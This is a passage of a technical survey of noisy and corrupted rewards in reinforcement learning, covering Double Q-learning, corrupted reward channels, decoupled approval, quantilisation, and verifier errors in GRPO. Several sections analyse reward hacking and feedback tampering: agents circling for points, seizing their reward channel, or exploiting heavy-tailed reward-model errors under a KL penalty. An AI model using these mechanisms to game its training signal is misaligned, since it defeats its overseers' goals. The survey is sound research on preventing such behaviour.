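That result assumes normally distributed reward noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, derived a lower bound for errors from any source, whether or not they are independent. Take $m$ equally good actions, each worth $V_*$, whose errors add up to zero and have mean square $C$. Then

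$$\max_a Q(a) \;\ge\; V_* + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

The maximum is smallest when $m-1$ value estimates are slightly too high by the same amount and one is far too low. For ten actions and $C = 0.21$, nine estimates would be 0.15 too high and the tenth 1.38 too low. Such patterns are unusual, so the typical bias in the example above is 0.7, not 0.15, and it rises as actions are added even though the bound falls.

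### Separating the choice from the valuation

Maximisation bias arises because the same error makes an action look best and then inflates its value. Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, and updates a randomly chosen one after each step. When it updates $Q_A$, it uses $Q_A$ to choose the next action but takes that action's value from $Q_B$:

$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big) - Q_A(s,a)\,\big]$$

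The two sets learn from different samples, so an action that looks good in $Q_A$ by luck is no more likely to look good in $Q_B$. This removes the bias when all the actions are equally good, but the estimate can be too low when they differ. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and $Q_A$ picks the wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Even if $Q_B$ is right on average, the combined estimate averages 0.8 instead of 1.

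Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured both errors on a grid of nine cells. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, and the true value of the starting state was 0.36. With shrinking step sizes, Q-learning overestimated that value by 14.43 and Double Q-learning underestimated it by 7.22. Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.05 came within 0.1 of the true value. However, they chose that step size after comparing several against the true value, which is unknown in real tasks.

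The usual version of double Q-learning for neural networks, Double DQN, takes its second estimate from the *target network*, an older copy of the main network that deep Q-networks already use to keep targets steady. The copy shares many of the main network's errors, so some bias remains. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two sets of estimates on different batches of experience, using one network with two outputs. Compared with Double DQN on 57 Atari video games, this reduced overestimation in 42 and improved performance in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true values, but scored lower overall than the shared network.

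### How much of the bias comes from reward noise

Overestimation can occur without reward noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that deep Q-networks substantially overestimated values in some Atari games, even though the games were deterministic. In games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began, and Double DQN was much more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues also fitted curves to exact, noise-free values at a limited number of points. The curves were wrong between those points, and taking the maximum over ten of them produced an upward bias.

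Wagenbach and Sabatelli's results show that random rewards or approximation error alone can cause overestimation. Their grid experiment used a lookup table, which has no approximation error, so the error of 14.43 came from random rewards. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with deterministic rewards, a deep Q-network overestimated a starting value of about 181 by 1,459.

How much reward noise adds to the overestimation bias depends on how large the network's own errors already are. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add, and the bias grows with the square root of the total. Suppose ten equally good actions have network errors with a standard deviation of 0.46. Adding reward noise that contributes another 0.46 raises the bias from 0.7 to 1.0. If the network errors already have a standard deviation of 2, the same noise raises the bias only from 3.08 to 3.16. An experiment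 that injects reward noise may therefore show little extra overestimation because the network was already very inaccurate.

### The boring areas trap

Maximisation bias makes noisy options look too good, but noise can also make an agent abandon a good option. Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *boring areas trap*. They used a step size of 0.05 and a bandit whose right arm paid 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and whose left arm always paid 0.

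If the agent values each pull separately, the formula for the running average gives the right arm's estimate a standard deviation of 0.40. A run of low rewards will eventually push that estimate below 0, and the agent then switches to the left arm. The right arm's estimate stays too low because the agent no longer samples it. The agent would switch back only if the left arm's estimate fell below the right's, which can't happen because the left arm always gives a reward of 0. The agent keeps choosing an overestimated action, which tends to correct the estimate, but it may never choose an underestimated action often enough to correct it.

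Vivanti and colleagues started 100 agents with a higher value estimate for the right arm, and all 100 ended up choosing the left arm. Their published update rule adds a discounted future value to each target. If the simulation had used that term, the left arm's estimate would have shrunk with every pull until the agent tried the right arm again, so the results fit a simulation that omits the term and treats each pull separately.

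A theorem in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) gives firmer support for the mechanism. It concerns a learner that usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far but sometimes picks at random. If one action's reward has no noise and the others have symmetric noise around the same mean, the learner chooses the noiseless action with probability approaching 1 as its random exploration fades. This preference can last for a while even if a noisy action is better on average. It disappears if the learner gives more weight to rewards from actions it was unlikely to choose, or adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely tried actions.

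Vivanti and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising (ASRN), adds more reward noise. For an initial period, it groups experiences by how much they change the value estimates and measures the spread of rewards in each group. It then adds zero-mean noise to bring every group up to the spread of the noisiest one. If the noisiest group has a standard deviation of 2.5, a group with a standard deviation of 1.5 receives noise with a standard deviation of 2. The left arm's estimate now fluctuates as well, so the agent can leave it. In the bandit experiment, most agents ended up on the right arm.

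In a driving simulator, a deep Q-network trained with ASRN drove longer than one trained without it, while adding the same small amount of noise everywhere made the drives shorter. The comparison appears to rest on a single training run for each method, so it is weak evidence. ASRN also needs enough early exploration to measure the noise, and it assumes the noise will not change later.

### What a critic adds

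*Actor-critic* methods train a policy, the actor, using a value estimate, the critic. If 100 steps remain, rewards aren't discounted and each reward has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 20. A target made from one reward and the critic's estimate of the rest contains new noise from only that reward, with a standard deviation of 2. But the critic's error for a given state is the same on every visit until the critic changes. If it overvalues a state by 0.5, every action that leads there gets too much credit, and a larger batch of episodes won't average that out.

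Many critics avoid the explicit maximum by estimating the value of the current policy, averaging over the actions it would take. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a small task, adding zero-mean noise to the values used in the targets. The critic that took a maximum learned faster, but its estimates settled too high. The noise had little effect on the critic that averaged.

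The actor can reintroduce the bias, because training moves it towards actions the critic overvalues. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) bounds the resulting overestimation in one update by a quantity proportional to the largest variance among the next action values. The bound is looser when the actor follows the critic more greedily. Özalp's algorithm trains a critic to predict both the mean and the spread of its targets, and subtracts a multiple of the spread from the value. This controls overestimation but also makes the agent avoid uncertain outcomes. That may be useful when the uncertainty reflects real risk, but if it comes from a noisy sensor, the agent may give up true reward to stay where the readings are steady.

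## Theory: when the observed reward is not the intended one

The results so far assume that the observed reward is correct on average. If the error is systematic, the agent's value estimates still converge as it observes more rewards, but to the wrong values.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a task as states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. To this they added a *corruption function* $C_s$, which turns the true reward $R(s)$ of each state into the observed reward:

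$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most states, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always reads 1, so in that state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The same model covers a badly chosen score, as in a boat-racing game where the agent earned points by circling instead of finishing the race. It also covers an agent that takes control of its own reward channel.

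The agent sees only $\hat R$, but its performance is measured by $R$. Its *regret* after $t$ steps is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected.

### Why more data makes it worse

Suppose the robot can work in the kitchen, where the true reward is 0.9 per step, or stand in the shower, where it is 0. The sensor's average reading is correct in the kitchen but is 1 in the shower. Each reading also has zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot takes the same number of readings in each place, then stays wherever the average reading is higher. The table compares this corrupt sensor with one that has the same noise but is correct on average in both places.

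| Readings in each place | Chance of choosing the shower, corrupt sensor | Chance of choosing the shower, zero-mean noise only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 92% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With zero-mean noise, ten readings make a mistake very unlikely. With the corrupt sensor, only noise ever sends the robot to the kitchen. Taking more readings removes that noise, which makes the robot more likely to choose the shower. Once there, it loses 0.9 per step for as long as it runs.

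Everitt and colleagues ran a similar test on a small grid. One to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps with four goal tiles, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. It would have earned about ten times as much true reward by standing on an empty tile. The results hardly varied across 100 runs, so comparing random seeds would not have revealed the problem.

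### Two impossibility results

Everitt and colleagues proved a *No Free Lunch theorem* that limits how well an agent can compensate for a sensor it knows might be wrong. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. In the mirror world the true reward of each state is $1-R(s)$, and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The agent's regret there is $M-G$. In the mirror world the best policy earns $t-m$, so the agent's regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to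 $M-m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Applying this to the world with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem.

This means the robot's reward reading might be corrupt in the shower and accurate in the kitchen, or the reverse, and the robot can't tell which, however often it visits them. With two rooms and no other information, the robot could reach the theorem's limit by ignoring the sensor and spending half its time in each.

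The mirror world requires a sensor that could be wrong everywhere, in a coordinated way. Designers can usually rule that out, so Everitt and colleagues also studied a much milder case. At most $q$ states are corrupt, and the task is easy in three ways:

- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- it can stay in any state it likes;
- good states are plentiful, with at least half of the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

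They considered two idealised agents. One maximises observed reward. The other holds probabilities over the possible worlds, updates them using the observed rewards, and maximises expected *true* reward. If two or more states can be corrupt, there are sets of worlds in which both agents have a worst-case regret per step, in the long run, of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states (leaving out any that the designers have guaranteed to be safe). With 100 states the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1, even though only two states are corrupt.

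After visiting every state, the second agent prefers one of them. But the same observed rewards could have come from a world in which that state's true reward is the minimum, $1/|S|$, and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Two corrupt states are enough for this, and further visits give the agent no new information. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs single out one preferred state, which almost all beliefs do.

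This result concerns the worst world, though. The second agent by definition does as well on average as its beliefs allow, so it may do well in practice if those beliefs accurately describe the likely sensor faults. The theorem shows that treating the reward as evidence about the goal, rather than as the goal itself, is not enough to guarantee good performance.

### Learning a state's reward from elsewhere

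In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the robot's sensor is faulty in the shower, the robot has no other source of information about the reward there. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while in another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen and ask a person how useful showering is.

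Their smallest example has two states, at most one of them corrupt, and each state has a true reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that in both states the agent receives a report that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent would see only a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It could rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true rewards, the one with 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

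If $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time, provided it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. At most $q$ of $2q+1$ such observations can be wrong, so the majority is always correct. One corrupt state therefore requires three observations, because two might disagree. If the agent then acts on the rewards it has learned, its average regret falls to zero.

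The vote works only if the error depends on where the agent is when it asks. If the person in the kitchen wrongly believes that showering is useful, the robot will hear the same wrong answer whichever room it asks from. Decoupling therefore helps much more with broken sensors and tampering than with mistaken judges.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted the idea to policy gradients. In each state their agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks a supervisor to rate the other, the query $k$. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the rating. Suppose the executed action can tamper with the feedback by adding an amount $c$ to whatever rating comes back. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating, the expected update is

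$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last factor is the average score, which is zero, so the tampering drops out.

Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing a button at 0, and that pressing the button adds 10 to the rating. An ordinary agent gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. A decoupled agent that chooses each action half the time gets the extra 10 on half of its queries about either action. Queries about working therefore average 6 and queries about pressing average 5, which preserves the true gap of 1. The bonus still arrives at random, with a standard deviation of 5. Decoupling has turned an exploitable error into zero-mean noise that the agent can average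 out.

Uesato and colleagues tested agents in a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering. Standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided this and still performed the task well. The agents' supervisor was a program whose ratings correctly reflected the long-term effects of each action, but a human's ratings may not. The proof also fails if the tampering affects some queries more than others, or if it replaces the rating instead of adding to it.

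### Quantilisation

The other remedy needs no extra feedback. A maximiser goes to the state with the highest observed reward, where an inflated reward does the most damage. Everitt and colleagues instead use a *quantilising* agent, an idea they take from Taylor (2016). It explores all the states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there.

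Take 100 states, one of them corrupt, with good states as plentiful as in the second theorem. At a threshold of 0.9, at least ten states qualify. At worst one of the ten is corrupt and worth 0, so the agent has at least a 90 per cent chance of landing on a state worth at least 0.9. Its expected true reward is at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and its regret is at most 0.19. A threshold of 0.8 would admit 20 states and guarantee $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. A threshold of 0.95 would admit only five and also guarantee 0.76. The best threshold is $1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which gives the general bound

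$$\text{regret per step} \le 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{q}{|S|}}\right)^2$$

With two corrupt states in 100 the bound is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the two agents in the impossibility theorem.

The bound depends heavily on there being many good states. On the small grid, most tiles were worth only 0.1, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent earned an average true reward of 0.765. With one goal tile it earned 0.049, less than the 0.45 it would get by choosing between the goal and the corrupt tile with equal probability. The results also varied widely between runs because the agent commits to one random choice in each run.

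Ordinary random exploration can't replace quantilisation. If nearly every action leads to the corrupt state, an agent that chooses actions at random will still end up there most of the time. Quantilisation has to randomise over sources of reward instead of over actions. In tasks where the agent can't earn its reward by staying in one place, this requires estimating the value of every policy, and Everitt and colleagues describe that version as unsuitable for practical use.

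### How far the worst cases apply

Optimisation can produce a bad case even when the sensors are not adversarial. If corrupt states were scattered at random, two of them would seldom be in exactly the wrong places for a reward-maximising agent. But Everitt and colleagues point out that search removes this protection, because the agent looks for the highest readings, and an inflated reading is more likely than an accurate one to be among them.

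Many kinds of corruption have a structure that an agent can use. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change smoothly, so that two states never differ in reward by more than the distance between them. A corrupt state then appears as a spike. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break this rule and removes the worst until no violations remain. It then gives each removed state the lowest reward that the rule allows, given the rewards of its remaining neighbours.

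They tested this on a grid of 25 cells where rewards fell by one per cell with distance from a goal. Two corner cells had a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11, next to a cell showing 7. The rule permits neighbouring cells to differ by only one, so the algorithm flagged the corners and restored the value of 6. PPO trained on the corrupt rewards collected a true reward of 48, compared with 64 for the best policy. With the detector it also reached 64, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as PPO trained on the true rewards. The guarantee holds only if at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, but the method also succeeded on a second grid where none did.

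Someone has to supply the distance measure, and the error has to stand out to be detected. Osei's dirt sensor gave the same reading for a covered cell as for a clean one, so there was no spike to detect.

Random flips are easier still to handle. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied rewards that change into other rewards with fixed probabilities, the same in every state. A confusion matrix $C$ lists these probabilities. They proved that Q-learning can still find the best policy if it corrects for known flip rates, though it may need up to about $1/\det(C)^2$ times as many samples. For right-or-wrong rewards, $\det(C)$ is Youden's $J$, so this factor is about 2 at $J = 0.7$ and 100 at $J = 0.1$. The result is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorem, which allows the corruption to differ from state to state in any way.

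Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, analysed a case between these extremes. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, an adversary replaces a reward with any number it likes, but it can't choose which rewards it gets to replace. Their version of Q-learning discards extreme readings before averaging. After $T$ samples its error is of order

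$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

More data removes the first term but not the second, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid an error the size of the second term. For example, an action might appear to give a reward of 20 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The action is worth 0.2 on average if those rewards are genuine but nothing if an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ inserted them, and the observed rewards look the same in both cases.

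An error of this kind can cause a plateau, but its size stays limited because most reward readings in every state are correct. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a corrupt state gives a wrong reward on every visit, so an agent that settles there soon trains almost entirely on false rewards. The share of wrong rewards in a data set is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows whether the agent can choose where they occur.

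### When a proxy reward can be gamed

The observed reward often comes from a *proxy*, a formula written to stand in for the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that increasing the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

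Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is safe, provided the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. Small changes in the true values can make a safe proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards each room equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5 together.

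The safe cases disappear once the policy can be random, as it is in most deep reinforcement learning. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 and has a true reward of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but has a true reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all random policies in any finite task, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered.

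An observed reward with zero-mean noise passes this test because its average ranks policies correctly, but a reward with almost any systematic error fails. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when training would never find the misranked policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser test in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts such a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, for an average of 1.5 rooms. The policy that maximises the kitchen-blind proxy cleans at least two rooms, so the proxy is not hackable by this test. However, the test covers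 only the end of optimisation, and a run may stop earlier.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Engineers who train language models on a learned reward usually try to limit gaming by keeping the model close to its starting point. They subtract a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities $P$ have moved from the original ones $Q$:

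$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this protection depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true reward.

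The model can do this by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ once in every $t$ tries, which raises the model's average reward by about 1 or more. The next table gives the KL divergence when the original model's error exceeded $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light one).

| Error threshold $t$ | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
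|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the cost falls towards zero as the errors become rarer and larger. The last model in that column behaves like the original 999,999 times in a million, so its true reward is almost unchanged.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty does raise true reward, without limit if true quality itself has no upper limit. Both conditions matter. In one of their examples, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average receive a score with an error of standard deviation 2, and the rest receive exact scores. The errors average to zero at every level of quality. Yet an output that scores above 6 is more than a million times likelier to be a middling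 one with a large error than a truly excellent one. However high one sets the bar, the average true quality of the outputs that clear it does not rise above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

This is consistent with the earlier result that zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged. A learned reward model scores a particular output the same way every time, so its error on that output is fixed and training can reinforce it. The errors cancel across outputs of similar quality, but the policy can produce only the overrated ones.

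It is unclear how often the heavy-tailed case arises. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring strings of text, the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. They could not search every possible string, and training may not find the policies in their theorem even where they exist. This failure cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit, as with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. Such a reward can still have exploitable errors, as in the first example, where the observed reward in the shower never exceeded 1.

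## Theory: right-or-wrong rewards with known error rates

When a verifier makes random errors with false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and false-negative rate $\rho^-$, an answer with true reward $r^*$ receives an observed reward $\tilde r$ that averages $\rho^+ + J\,r^*$, where $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A right answer therefore earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. Rad and colleagues used this gap to derive an equation for how quickly GRPO removes wrong answers or makes them more common.

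### The J law

Suppose a model answers one particular question wrongly with probability $b$, and a single parameter $z$ controls this through $b = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The average observed reward of its answers is

$$q = 1-\rho^- - J\,b$$

Every reward is 0 or 1, so rewards with mean $q$ have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to compute advantages are close to $q$ and $\sigma$. A right answer receives an average reward of $1-\rho^-$, so its average advantage is $Jb/\sigma$. A wrong answer receives an average reward of $\rho^+$, so its average advantage is $-J(1-b)/\sigma$.

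The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by a score. Raising $z$ makes wrong answers likelier, so the score is $1-b$ for a wrong answer and $-b$ for a right one. Weighting the two products by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an average push on $z$ of $-b(1-b)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $b$ by $b(1-b)$ times as much, so with a step size of $\alpha$

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\alpha\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2$$

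where $t$ counts training steps.

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the share of wrong answers, $b$, rises or falls. It falls towards zero if $J$ is above 0 and rises towards one if $J$ is below 0, in which case the model unlearns what it could already do. At $J = 0$, $b$ doesn't change on average, but it still drifts at random because real groups are small, as gene frequencies do in a small population. Verifiers with $J = 0.05$ and $J = -0.05$ are almost equally inaccurate, yet training with them leads to opposite extremes in the long run. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition.

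The factor in brackets is largest when half the answers are wrong and zero when all are wrong. So a model that never answers a question correctly can't learn to do so from the verifier, however accurate the verifier is.

Rad and colleagues also model several right methods and several wrong ones. When $J$ is above 0, the right method that was most common at the start crowds out the other right methods. The remaining wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong methods, which makes them slower to remove. When $J$ is below 0, the pattern reverses, and the model concentrates on its most common mistake.

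### How much the noise slows learning

A verifier with 30 per cent false negatives and 20 per cent false positives has a $J$ of 0.5. When half the model's answers are wrong, $q$ is 0.45 and $\sigma$ is 0.497, almost the same as the 0.5 of a perfect verifier. The equation therefore gives about half the speed it gives for a perfect verifier.

Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps. This holds only near the midpoint, because $\sigma$ also changes with $b$. Integrating the equation from 50 per cent wrong answers gives the following training times, as multiples of the time a perfect verifier needs.

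| Verifier (all have $J = 0.5$) | Down to 10% wrong | Down to 1% wrong | Down to 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% false positives, no false negatives | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 20% false positives, 30% false negatives | 2.4 | 5.1 | 15 |
| No false positives, 50% false negatives | 2.4 | 5.5 | 16 |

False negatives cause the growing delay. Once a model is nearly always right, a perfect verifier gives almost every answer a reward of 1, so $\sigma$ shrinks to about $\sqrt{b}$. Dividing by this small number enlarges the few differences that remain. The equation becomes $db/dt \approx -\alpha\,b^{3/2}$, and its solution is

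$$b \approx \frac{4}{\alpha^2 t^2}$$

A verifier with false negatives keeps rejecting some right answers, so the rewards still vary and $\sigma$ stays near $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}$, which is 0.46 in the example. The enlargement disappears, the rate becomes proportional to $b^2$, and

$$b \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\alpha J\,t}$$

Cutting the remaining mistakes tenfold now takes ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many with a perfect verifier. False positives don't have this effect because few wrong answers remain for the verifier to accept.

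The comparison reverses on hard problems. Rad and colleagues trained a model that initially solved about 13 per cent of a set of programming problems. With a verifier that had 70 per cent false negatives and no false positives, it reached 16.0 per cent. With a second verifier that had the two rates swapped, it reached 14.6 per cent. They link this to the late-time formulas, but those formulas predict better results with the second verifier. The value of $\sigma$ early in training explains the result better. When 87 per cent of answers are wrong, the first verifier rejects nearly every answer, so $\sigma$ is 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the second. The law then predicts that the model learns about 2.3 times as fast with the first verifier. This estimate is rough because it treats all the problems as equally hard.

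### Rate and end point

As long as $J$ is positive, $b$ eventually goes to zero under the equation. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate". The claim requires unlimited training and an objective that contains only the reward.

Many training runs also subtract a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. The reward's push gets weaker as $J/\sigma$ falls, but the penalty's pull stays the same, so the two balance at a worse point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analysed this balance. If $s$ is the final success rate, $s_0$ the starting one and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, then

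$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma}$$

Starting from 50 per cent with a heavy penalty of $\beta = 2$, a model settles at about 76 per cent with a perfect verifier and at 62 per cent with the verifier from the example. More training doesn't close that gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on the penalty, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the model ends above 99.9 per cent with either verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that a model trained with the noisy verifier always ends below one trained with a perfect verifier but, when $J$ is positive, still ends above where it started.

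Limited training has a similar effect without any penalty, because the run stops while the slower learner is still behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extra computing power could make up for verifier errors. Two small language models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with injected errors and different numbers of answers per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in computing power helped less than the last.

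This is weaker evidence against the law than it seems. Sampling more answers makes each update more precise, but the law predicts slower learning even with perfectly precise updates. To catch up, the model needs more steps or larger ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also found that false negatives did damage faster than false positives, the opposite of the programming result. Both findings are consistent with the law if the models were already solving most of the maths problems, though this is a conjecture.

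### Errors inside a group

The J law describes averages over very large groups. A real group might contain eight answers, and one mistake can dominate its update. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them. The group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.331, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-0.125}{0.331} \approx 2.65$$

and the other seven get −0.38 each. A perfect verifier would have rejected all eight, making every advantage zero. If the group had instead contained four right answers, all accepted, the same mistake would have had an advantage of only 0.77. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which lowers 2.65 to 2.47.)

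If the errors are random, the mistaken reward goes to a different kind of wrong answer each time, so the updates cancel over many groups, although they add variance. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the only accepted answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875.

Errors can also affect a whole group at once, for instance if a fault inverts every verdict on a question. Each reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, the mean becomes one minus the old mean, and the standard deviation doesn't change. Every advantage keeps its size and switches sign. If this happens to a group with probability $p$, and $A$ stands for the clean advantages, the average is

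$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

When all the rewards in 20 per cent of groups are inverted, the average signal is 60 per cent as strong as the clean one and still points the right way. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derived this result in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and compared group inversion with flipping each answer's reward independently at the same rate. Each answer's average reward is the same in both cases, but its average advantage may differ because GRPO normalises each group separately. If a group contains eight wrong answers, inverting their rewards gives all eight a reward of 1, so the model learns nothing from them. Independent flips at 20 per cent create false differences between the rewards in about 83 per cent of such groups.

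Plesner and colleagues also analysed a case with separate group-wide faults for the two error types. One fault makes the verifier reject all the right answers in a group, and the other makes it accept all the wrong ones. With rates of 30 and 20 per cent, 56 per cent of groups keep their advantages, both faults together reverse the advantages in 6 per cent, and 38 per cent have identical rewards and so provide no training signal. The average signal is again $J = 0.5$ times the clean one. Swapping the two rates changes none of these figures, so an experiment of this design can't show which error type is worse. The calculations ignore clipping, which treats positive and negative advantages differently and so can break the exact symmetry.

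### Correcting for known error rates

An engineer who knows both error rates can recover the true reward on average. The expected observed reward is $\rho^+ + J r^*$, so subtracting $\rho^+$ and dividing by $J$ leaves $r^*$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

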